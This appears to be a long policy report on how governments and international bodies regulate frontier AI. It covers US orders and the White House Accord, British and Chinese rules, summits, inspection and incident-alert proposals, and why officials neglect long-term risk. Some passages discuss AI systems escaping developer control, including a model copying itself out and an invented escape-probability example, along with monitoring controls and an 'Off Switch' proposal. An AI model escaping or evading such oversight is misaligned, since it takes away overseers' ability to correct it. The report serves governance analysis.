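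Under one reported term, the company would keep the model in a high-security environment during the review and limit its own employees' access. If companies comply, this would reduce the danger from internal use, which the EU may be unable to regulate. The protection would last at most 30 days.

Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, objected that the public cannot rely on a rulebook that only companies may read. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October the Commerce Department was running the reviews and had used them for leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

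### How long can US officials delay a release?

In practice, federal officials can delay a closed American model by a few weeks. The Anthropic order lasted 18 days, Altman expected the limits on GPT-5.6 to last a couple of weeks, and the voluntary review allows up to 30 days. Nobody has tested whether officials could hold back a model for months against its developer's wishes. A delay that long would cause larger losses, giving the company much more reason to go to court.

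Export controls are also a poor tool for preventing loss of control. They restrict who may use a model, so a developer that could verify its users' nationality might keep serving Americans. They don't stop the developer from training the model further or running it internally with American staff.

Informal pressure may matter more than any formal power. The Commerce Department has shown that it can shut down a product overnight, so a company has good reason to agree when officials ask for a delay. But this influence depends on what a particular administration wants, and officials could use it against a company they dislike. Some observers suspected that this happened to Anthropic, because the defence department had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, but the episode isn't enough to show whether they were right.

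### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After the summer's incidents, the administration turned to promises by the companies. The accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September describes four layers of protection, according to Mascellino:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
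2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently.
4. A committee of independent board members that oversees the work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord's structure is sensible. It resembles the three lines of defence that British public bodies use, with the board on top, and its first layer covers the kind of failure that led to the attack on Hugging Face. But the accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". It mentions possible future laws, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic described it as only "a start", Basu reported.

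According to Curi, Scott Kupor, a senior official who works on the policy, thinks securities law could make audits and reports to boards almost as powerful as regulation. A company that misleads investors about an audit could face lawsuits. This gives listed companies a reason to be honest about their safeguards, but it doesn't require the safeguards to be good. Investors can also accept a risk that the rest of the public would reject.

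On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. The group agreed to commission a report on risks that include "model control and accountability", but did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

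The task force is also building a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification. Without a law requiring notification, it is unclear what they could do about a late one beyond applying the kind of pressure they used in June.

In early December the six companies agreed to dates for carrying out the accord. The dates appear in a White House statement described in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

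| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor and publish a schedule for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic standards for those controls, and try to have independent board members meet to check that the company is complying |

Because the promises have dates, anyone will be able to check in January whether a company has named an auditor. But the audit itself has no deadline, so a company could meet every date without anyone having examined a model. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to offend its client. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, have not signed.

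### Britain's missing bill

The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, the Labour government has not introduced a bill to create them. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026, but Business Quarter reported in December that Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first. He plans to seek these through a proposed G20 agreement called the Manchester Compact.

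There is a reasonable case for this order, since the leading developers are mostly American and strict British rules might lead them to release models late in Britain or withhold them from its testing institute. An international agreement would make either harder. But G20 governments disagree about regulation, so Britain could wait years for principles that would still need national laws to enforce them. In the meantime, it could pass a modest law, such as one giving the institute access to models before their release.

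For now Britain relies on general laws, such as those on data protection and computer misuse. In a severe emergency, ministers could also make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. These lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. Such regulations might allow the government to disconnect a data centre in Britain, but not one in the United States.

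### China's rules

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. Before launching a public AI service that could influence opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the government. In this sense, China has the kind of approval system that Trump's order ruled out. The Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, leads enforcement, and authorities can order a company to correct a breach or suspend its service.

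China's approval system was not designed mainly for catastrophic risk. Much of the assessment concerns a model's output to users, including political content that the government forbids. The 2023 rules also exclude models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. A separate government-backed safety framework discusses loss of control, but it is guidance. China's experience shows that a government can require approval before release and still have a large AI industry, but it provides much less evidence about whether such approval prevents disasters.

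### Which duties bind

Developers have binding duties in the EU, California and China, and will have them in New York from January 2027. The commitments under Order 14409 and the White House Accord are voluntary, as is testing by the British institute. Most of the binding American duties concern plans and reports. These could give officials much better information about a dangerous model, but the company would still decide whether to stop it.

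| Regime | Who sets the rules | Who enforces them | Can officials stop a model? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | EU legislators | European Commission, with fines of up to 3% of sales | Yes, in the EU market | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | The state, though companies write their own safety plans | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state | Attorney general, with fines of up to $3 million | No | From January 2027 |
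| Order 14409 and the August framework | Federal agencies, partly in secret | Nobody | No | No |
| US export controls | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | It did so for 18 days, on a disputed legal basis | Yes, while an order is in force |
| White House Accord | The companies and the White House | The companies' boards and auditors | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No rules specific to advanced AI | Existing regulators, under general laws | Only through temporary emergency regulations | No AI-specific duties |
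| China's 2023 rules | Central government | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | Yes, for public services | Yes |

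## What have international bodies achieved so far?

International bodies have reviewed the science of AI risk and obtained voluntary promises from companies and governments. Outside the EU, none of them can inspect a developer or stop a model. The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, which could matter more than any declaration, but they have published little about how the warnings would work.

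### Why one careful country may not be enough

A government can regulate the developers on its own territory, but its citizens are also exposed to risks from other countries. A pathogen designed with AI in one country would spread to others, and anyone can copy a downloadable model across a border. A country that is careful about AI may also lose investment and military strength to one that isn't.

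A simple model with invented numbers shows how two governments that both want safety can still end up in a race. Each can develop AI carefully or in a hurry. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 10. If only one hurries, it gains a lead worth 4 and its rival loses 4. Each country that hurries also raises the chance of a disaster that would hit both, which lowers each country's payoff by 3 on average.

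| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 3, B gets 11 |
| **A hurries** | A gets 11, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Country A does better by hurrying, whatever country B does. Hurrying gets A 11 instead of 10 if B is careful, and 4 instead of 3 if B hurries. B faces the same choice, so both hurry and get 4 each, although each would have got 10 if both had been careful.

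The result depends on the lead being worth more than the added danger. If each hurrying country added an average harm of 5 instead of 3, a country that hurried alone would get 9 instead of 10, and neither country would need a treaty to hold back. So if the danger is very large, convincing governments of it might be enough. If it is smaller but still serious, governments also need an agreement and some way to check that the other side is keeping it.

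Checking compliance works best when the countries face the same choice every year. A country that breaks the agreement gains 1 in the first year. If its rival finds out and starts hurrying too, both then get 4 a year instead of 10, so the country that cheated loses more than it gained. But it could still come out ahead if nobody notices for several years, or if a short lead in AI turns out to be permanent.

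Governments don't know how large the danger is. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments based on climate change, in which players can pay to avoid a shared disaster. When players were unsure where the danger point was, contributions collapsed, even among people who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate.

### The AI summits

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023. The declarations from all four are voluntary.

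| Summit | Main result |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, Britain, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies promised to publish safety plans and define the risks they would consider intolerable |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries signed a broad declaration, but the United States and Britain refused |
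| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration centred on access to AI and its benefits |

More countries have attended the summits as the meetings have focused less on catastrophic risk. Ministers in Seoul hoped to agree on thresholds for severe risk in time for the Paris summit, but no thresholds were agreed there. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, partly because, it said, the statement did too little on national security.

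The Seoul promises have had the most practical effect. Several companies published safety plans, and California and the EU have since required the largest developers to have similar plans. This suggests that voluntary promises can lead to laws, though legislators might have acted anyway.

### The safety report and the testing network

The Bletchley summit also commissioned a scientific review, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026. A panel nominated by about 30 governments and several international organisations advised them. The report summarises the evidence and avoids recommending policies.

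In the two-country model, this kind of review can change what governments believe about the dangers of hurrying. But it can influence only governments that are willing to listen, and the United States, which supported the first edition, did not back the second.

Government testing institutes have formed an international network. The United States helped to establish it in 2024, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Its ten founding members included Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not China. The members have run joint tests to find out why different teams get different results from the same model. Any treaty that relies on testing needs this work. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

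The network has no power over companies. Each member can share only what it has learned in its own country, so if a developer refuses to let the British institute test a model, the institute has no test results for that model to share with the network.

### The United Nations

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and an annual conference on AI, both limited to non-military uses. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

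The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. The report covers seven areas, from security to child safety, so catastrophic risk is only part of its subject. The panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio, who also co-chairs the panel, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Because he leads both reviews, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

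The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that governments want a panel's assessments to take account of politics, while scientists need freedom from political influence, and that institutions lose their authority when they fail to balance the two. The UN's climate panel, the obvious precedent, has given governments a common account of the science since 1990. Governments have used it to negotiate treaties, but global emissions continued to rise for decades.

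The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026. Governments, companies, academics and campaigners spent two days discussing how to regulate AI, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The next meeting is due in New York in 2027. The chairs summarise the discussion, and governments do not have to negotiate a common position. This makes it easier for nearly every country to attend, including those with no AI industry, but it also means that the meetings create no new obligations.

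### Existential risk in UN documents

The UN began to discuss existential risk before it had a body for AI. In *Our Common Agenda* (2021), Secretary-General António Guterres discussed threats to humanity's survival and duties to future generations. In the Pact for the Future (2024), member states declared that the world faced "rising catastrophic and existential risks".

This language had some practical effect. The Pact included the Global Digital Compact, in which governments promised to create the scientific panel and the Dialogue, and both were operating within two years. Governments were more cautious about emergency powers. Guterres, the secretary-general, had proposed an "Emergency Platform" that would automatically bring together governments, companies and others in a major global crisis, but in the Pact governments only asked him to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response within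 its existing authority.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, have made more specific promises to each other than to the UN. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

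*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical. The main difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

Before the next talks in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would share testing methods and set up a direct way to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

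Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human was involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency's account quoted Xi's call to keep AI under human control but did not mention any agreement on military decisions (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

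The two governments are still competing for the lead in AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent argued that American companies needed to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The Manchester Compact

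Britain hopes to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to bring more countries into an agreement, the Manchester Compact. Burnham proposed four "guardrails" for it in November 2026, as set out by the Prime Minister's Office:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
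3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Meeting the second and third guardrails would probably require laws on incident reports and access for outside experts. Britain has neither for advanced AI, so the Compact would require changes in Britain too. The first guardrail is much harder to meet because it depends on a control method that nobody has invented. Burnham's outline also sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI and gives countries no way to check on one another.

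The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The offer may be one of the most useful parts of the plan, because many governments cannot test an advanced model themselves.

Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, says Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who brought the G20 together after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 the G20 created the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates standards for banks and markets but cannot impose them. Many governments have since put those standards into national law. The Manchester Compact could work the same way, but Brown was dealing with a crisis that had already cost governments a great deal, and most of them wanted stricter rules.

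Enikos calls the plan a "coalition of the willing" and reports that Burnham must deal with American reservations and Chinese ambitions. China has proposed its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. A coalition could agree sooner by leaving out reluctant countries, but without the United States and China it would not cover most of the leading developers.

### How long agreement takes

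The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, suggest that a treaty on advanced AI could take a very long time. Governments decided in November 2013 to discuss these weapons under a UN arms convention. In November 2023 they asked a group of experts to work out what an agreement might contain, but left open whether it would be binding. They did not agree to begin drafting rules until November 2026. The United States has long preferred a non-binding agreement.

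The talks took 13 years to reach the drafting stage. ChatGPT appeared nine years in, so the technology changed greatly while diplomats were still discussing whether to write rules for it.

This is close to a worst case, because the convention works by consensus, which lets one government block progress, and several governments want the weapons. After a disaster, countries can move much faster. The Chernobyl nuclear reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of September governments had adopted a treaty that requires countries to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. But Mengesha argues that governments have to prepare before an AI disaster rather than learn from experience, as they did with nuclear power, because AI incidents could be too severe and leave too little time to respond.

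### Inspections

Many proposals for stronger international oversight of AI take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their starting point. The IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't use civilian nuclear material to build them. Each country declares its material, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. They use seals and cameras to detect changes between visits. If a government breaks the rules, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council.

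An AI inspectorate would probably count advanced chips instead of uranium. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that training the most capable models requires many thousands of them. Inspectors would have to verify that:

- a country has declared all its large data centres
- the chips it has bought are in those data centres
- nobody is using them to train a model beyond the agreed limits
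- new models have passed whatever tests the agreement requires.

Satellite images, electricity use and chip makers' sales records could help with the first two. It is much harder to know what a chip is doing, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions one day and train a prohibited model the next. An inspector who looked closely enough to be sure might also learn commercial or military secrets. Unlike stolen uranium, a stolen model can also be copied as many times as the thief's storage allows.

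The nuclear system places its strictest duties on countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the United States, China and the other recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. This political weakness would matter even more for AI, because inspectors would have to start with the most powerful countries, which have the most advanced systems. Even a weaker country can refuse inspections, as North Korea did when it expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002, four years before it tested a nuclear weapon.

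### Mandatory alerts

A duty to warn other countries would be less intrusive, and governments already have one for disease outbreaks. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, a government has 48 hours to assess a worrying outbreak. If the outbreak might become an international emergency, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within another 24 hours. The WHO can also ask a government to confirm reports from other sources, but it cannot fine a government that stays silent.

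An AI version would require companies to tell their own government about a serious incident, and that government to tell the others. The agreement would need a way to verify whether an incident had happened, how serious it was and whether the danger had passed. If a country reported nothing, it would be hard to tell whether nothing had gone wrong or its government was hiding something.

Governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but fails to make itself more capable. This might be a narrow escape or the start of a disaster. The IAEA has a standard scale for nuclear events, so officials don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. The US-China channel would be more useful with a similar scale.

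Mengesha also proposes a register in which companies, cloud providers and public agencies would record in advance what they would do in particular scenarios. Some would post a bond, which they would lose if they broke their promises. Mengesha designed this with a single public authority in mind, but two governments could exchange plans in a similar way.

The health rules also show why a country might keep quiet. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, other countries quickly banned flights from southern Africa. Similarly, if a government reported an AI incident, its country's companies might lose foreign customers. Governments would have more reason to report incidents if an alert brought technical help, or if other governments agreed not to punish early reporting.

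### An agreed ability to halt AI

Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want countries to be able to jointly stop the development of advanced AI. They call this ability an "Off Switch" and distinguish it from a decision to use it. Governments would first build the legal and technical means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work. Later, they could agree to a halt that lasted until researchers had good reason to think progress was safe, which might take decades.

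Barnett and Scher believe the present path will likely end in catastrophe, possibly including human extinction. Someone who finds this far too pessimistic could still want an Off Switch, just as a factory owner who expects no accidents still installs an emergency stop.

A halt would require all the checks an inspectorate makes, and more. Governments would have to verify that nobody was training a powerful model in secret and that existing models were secure against theft. They might also have to control research, because better methods can reduce the number of chips needed for training. If that number fell far enough, inspectors would have to watch many smaller data centres as well as the few largest. Barnett and Scher list about 400 unanswered research questions across the futures they consider. One is which computers governments would have to monitor after a halt began, so their plan is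 not yet ready to become a treaty.

They rate a successful halt as having a low risk of loss of control, misuse and war, but a medium risk of locking in a bad political order. A body strong enough to stop AI development everywhere could be hard to remove if it abused its power. A halt would also delay AI's benefits.

Barnett and Scher also consider a future in which countries hold one another back by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. This would need much less cooperation, but each government would have to see what its rivals were doing, and Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high.

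### Would powerful countries comply?

All three designs face the objection that a powerful country will ignore an agreement when it wants to. *What if states don't listen?*, an essay on existential risk and state sovereignty, argues that people who work on these risks have mostly tried to inform governments, help them or give them better incentives. None of these approaches works on a government that understands the danger and still refuses to act.

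The essay replies that powerful countries do sometimes accept limits. The United States has lost nearly half of its cases at the World Trade Organization and China has lost a third, yet both have generally respected the rulings because they benefit from the wider trading system. This example is weaker now because the United States has blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, leaving the organisation's highest court unable to hear cases since December 2019.

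Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union offers better evidence, because the two rivals each feared that the other would cheat. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles in less than four years and let each other's inspectors watch. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it. By contrast, the 1972 convention banning biological weapons has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

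Rivals can keep a limited agreement for decades if they can check on each other and both gain from it. Like the biological weapons convention, the reported US-China promise on military decisions is hard to check, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether a person or a machine ordered an attack. A limit on very large data centres would be easier to check, at least while developers still need so many chips.

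An incident channel is probably the easiest place to start, because it reveals few secrets and each government would want a warning if the other side's AI escaped. But even if both governments reported every accident promptly, they would still have a reason to race to build the next model.

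## Why do public bodies find long-term reasoning hard?

A government can accept that AI is dangerous, employ experts to measure the danger and still put off acting. Voters may not reward prevention, officials have more urgent work, the formal methods for ranking risks can leave AI out, and models change faster than legislatures pass laws. The evidence for some of these obstacles is weaker than people often assume, and several of them affect companies and donors too.

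### Do voters reward prevention?

The best-known evidence on voters comes from American natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in about 3,000 counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They tested whether the president's party did better in a county after spending there rose, allowing for disaster damage, its previous result there and national swings.

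Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the US president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote, while preparedness spending had no measurable effect. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

That balance was probably very wasteful. Healy and Malhotra estimated what preparedness saved as follows:

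1. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million.
2. It reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%.
3. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent.

Flood defences last for more than one cycle. Assuming a 4% interest rate, and that defences lose 6% of their value each year, Healy and Malhotra estimate a total saving of about $15 per dollar spent. Both figures are rough. The margin of error around the 0.105% means the saving in the first cycle could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar. The figures are also averages, so the next project might save less than earlier ones did.

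"Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy" doesn't show that voters are short-sighted, despite its title. Relief spending in the last year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, which Healy and Malhotra took as evidence against short-sightedness. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but gave no measurable reward for collective relief, such as clearing debris. These results suggest that AI safety will struggle to win votes because it offers no direct payments to individuals, rather than because voters are indifferent to the future.

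Later surveys found much more support for prevention. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. When asked about imaginary governors seeking re-election, respondents rewarded spending on prevention more than spending on relief.

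People may say this to a pollster and vote differently. But Gilens and colleagues also found that state and local ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures. They attribute the earlier result to voters hearing a lot about relief after a disaster but very little about preparedness, and so not knowing whom to reward. Federal preparedness spending was also small enough to miss. In the three years before the 2004 election, it came to about 53 cents per person, excluding grants to fire departments that were mostly meant for dealing with terrorism.

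Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, summarised in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, found that state legislators typically believed the public cared more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one.

A serious AI accident may not change voters' minds about prevention. In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief. People who had lived through a disaster did not consistently choose more preparation. In separate experiments, facts about the costs and benefits of a flood dam changed support for building it. A national shock such as the attacks of September 2001 may have a larger effect than a local flood, but this research suggests that voters also need to hear what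 prevention would achieve.

None of these studies covered AI. Floods are familiar, and engineers can estimate how much damage a dam will prevent. A politician who backs AI safety has no such estimate to offer, and if the policy works, voters will not see what it prevented.

### What officials say stops them

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Some were officials in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies or campaign groups. The interviews ran from late 2019 to 2020, so some predate Covid-19 and all predate ChatGPT.

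Most were sceptical that existing institutions could handle a global catastrophe. They described several barriers:

- **Funding follows events.** A senior epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to get steady money because politicians treat each emergency as an unpredictable exception.
- **Lawmakers lack time.** One interviewee compared them to single parents with three jobs, who can think only about the next thing.
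- **Ministries use different terms.** Health officials who ask a finance ministry for "preparedness" money have no standard definition of it and no clear return to point to.
- **The subject sounds eccentric.** One interviewee hoped to be able to mention existential risk to a general without seeming like a "doomsday prepper".
- **Countries compete.** Governments put their own citizens first and don't want to fall behind economically or militarily.

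Nathan and Hyams conclude that only some of these barriers are built into political institutions. Elections and rivalry between states are hard to change, but catastrophic risk is also overlooked almost by accident, because busy people have no familiar words for it and no routine that brings it to their attention. When pressed, the interviewees resisted the idea that political incentives explained everything.

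One of them had persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress to change a few words in a directive, which released a significant amount of money for ethics research even though the member had little interest in the subject. One well-placed person can do a lot, but much can then depend on that person staying in the job.

The study included only sixteen people, recruited partly through the researchers' contacts, so it cannot show how common any of these views is. Some participants did not work directly on catastrophic risk. The study is more useful as a list of possible mechanisms, several of which also appear in Britain's method for assessing risks.

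### How a new AI risk drops off the list

Britain's public risk register comes from a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. An internal guide published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) sets out the rules for an earlier assessment, apparently from 2019. To be included, a risk had to have a credible possibility of occurring within two years, which generally meant at least a 1-in-100,000 chance in the next year. Officials could include an attack below that figure if they had credible evidence that someone was willing and able to carry it out and that Britain was vulnerable.

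An example with invented numbers shows how these rules could affect a new risk. Suppose experts think an AI model might accidentally escape from its developer's computers, and that nobody could then shut it down. They put the chance at 1 in 2 million this year and expect it to grow tenfold each year as models improve.

| Year | Chance of an escape in that year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 200,000 |
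| 3 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 200 |

The chance over the first two years is about 1 in 180,000, so officials would leave the risk out. Over five years it is about 1 in 180, or 0.56%, which would score 2 out of 5 for likelihood in the 2026 register. By the time the risk qualified, the government would have lost years of preparation time.

Experts would also disagree about how likely a risk is. If one said 1 in 200 and another said 1 in 2 million, officials could set the risk aside because there was "not enough evidence to be able to assess it". Hilton criticised this approach in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, a submission to a House of Lords committee based partly on 12 interviews with civil servants. Setting a minimum probability for considering a risk works only if somebody can estimate the probability reasonably well, so it tends to exclude the risks that experts understand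 least.

The government has since fixed part of the problem. According to the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, officials now look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, but still only two years ahead for malicious threats. An AI system that acts against its developer's wishes doesn't fit neatly into either category. Mengesha and colleagues treat the 1-in-100,000 floor as if it still applies, but the Cabinet Office's public account of the newer method doesn't mention it.

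The longer window would keep the invented example in the assessment if officials treated it as a possible accident. But the same reform removed chronic risks, and the UK Government classes AI as one. For its separate analysis of chronic risks, the government uses workshops and scenarios because it considers probability-based methods less effective for slow, connected problems. This approach is reasonable for AI's gradual effects on jobs or public trust, but poorly suited to an escape that could happen in an afternoon.

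Capping impact scores creates another difficulty. On the scale Hilton described, every event that killed more than 1,000 people in Britain received the top score of 5, so a minister who saw only the scores could not tell Covid-19 from the death of everyone in the country. Each step up the scale represented about five times as many deaths. Without the cap, Covid-19 would have scored 8 and the death of everyone in the country 11.

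Officials have good reasons for some of these limits. A list of every imaginable disaster would be useless to a hospital or a fire service, and many disasters need the same response. If an AI system caused a power cut, existing plans for power cuts would help, though they would help less if the system attacked the grid again whenever engineers restored it. Hilton thought that Britain assessed risks very well compared with other countries, so other governments may have worse versions of the same problem.

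New entries still tend to follow events. Officials added volcanic ash in 2012, after eruptions in Iceland grounded flights, although records from the 1700s had already shown the danger. The government added seven risks in July 2026, according to Defence Online (2026). The UK Government says one of them, "digital resilience failure", builds on lessons from the global IT outage of July 2024, and another reflects reported cyberattacks on the water sector.

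### How much is a future harm worth today?

Once a risk is on the list, officials have to decide how much to spend on it. They discount later costs and benefits, as Shulman and Thornley did in their calculation:

**value today = future value ÷ (1 + yearly rate)^(number of years)**

HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets Britain's standard discount rate at 3.5% a year after inflation. According to its *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), the rate has three parts. Two percentage points are included because people are expected to be richer in future, so an extra pound will matter less to them. Another half a point reflects a preference for having things sooner, and 1 point is an adjustment for catastrophic risk. The rate falls for effects more than 30 years away, and a lower rate applies to health.

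US agencies have traditionally used discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The table shows what a future harm of 1 billion pounds or dollars is worth today at each rate.

| Official rate | Harm in 5 years | Harm in 30 years | Harm in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK standard rate (3.5%, then falling) | £842 million | £356 million | £51 million |
| UK health rate (1.5%, then falling) | £928 million | £640 million | £275 million |
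| US lower rate (3%) | $863 million | $412 million | $52 million |
| US higher rate (7%) | $713 million | $131 million | $1.2 million |

At a discount rate of 7%, an agency should spend no more than $1.2 million today to prevent a certain loss of $1 billion a century from now. At 3%, the limit is 45 times higher. The choice of rate matters a great deal for nuclear waste or climate change.

Britain's Treasury gives future benefits less weight partly because a catastrophe might stop anyone from enjoying them. This adjustment is odd to apply to a programme that would make such a catastrophe less likely. Without the adjustment, which adds one percentage point to the discount rate, the £1 billion harm in 30 years would be valued today at £477 million instead of £356 million.

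Discounting matters much less if the danger from AI is near. At Britain's standard discount rate, a harm five years away keeps 84% of its value, and one that arrives within a year, as Amodei warned in September, keeps nearly all of it. Shulman and Thornley's programme also passed their cautious test at a 7% discount rate over ten years. So people who expect dangerous AI within a decade cannot blame discount rates for much of the neglect. The probability of a disaster, which is disputed, affects the result far more.

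### Owners, staff and secrecy

A risk that crosses several departments needs someone to argue for it. Under the rules the Inquiry published, a department or agency that wanted to add a risk had to make the case to a cross-government group. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, departments also score the risks they own. Hilton's interviewees suspected that some departments overstated or played down risks to change the priority those risks received. An AI disaster could involve the science, defence, interior and health ministries, and each has a reason to leave the work and the cost to another.

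Even a body that clearly owns a risk may prepare badly for it. Hilton found that no central body made sure departments wrote adequate plans, and that departments had no pool of experts to help them. As a result, the quality of plans varied greatly.

People also change jobs before anyone can judge their work. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit, lost office eight months later. Staff move too, as when officials left pandemic planning to prepare for a no-deal Brexit. But programmes can survive turnover. The Conservatives set up Britain's AI testing institute, and the Labour government has kept it and promised it more money.

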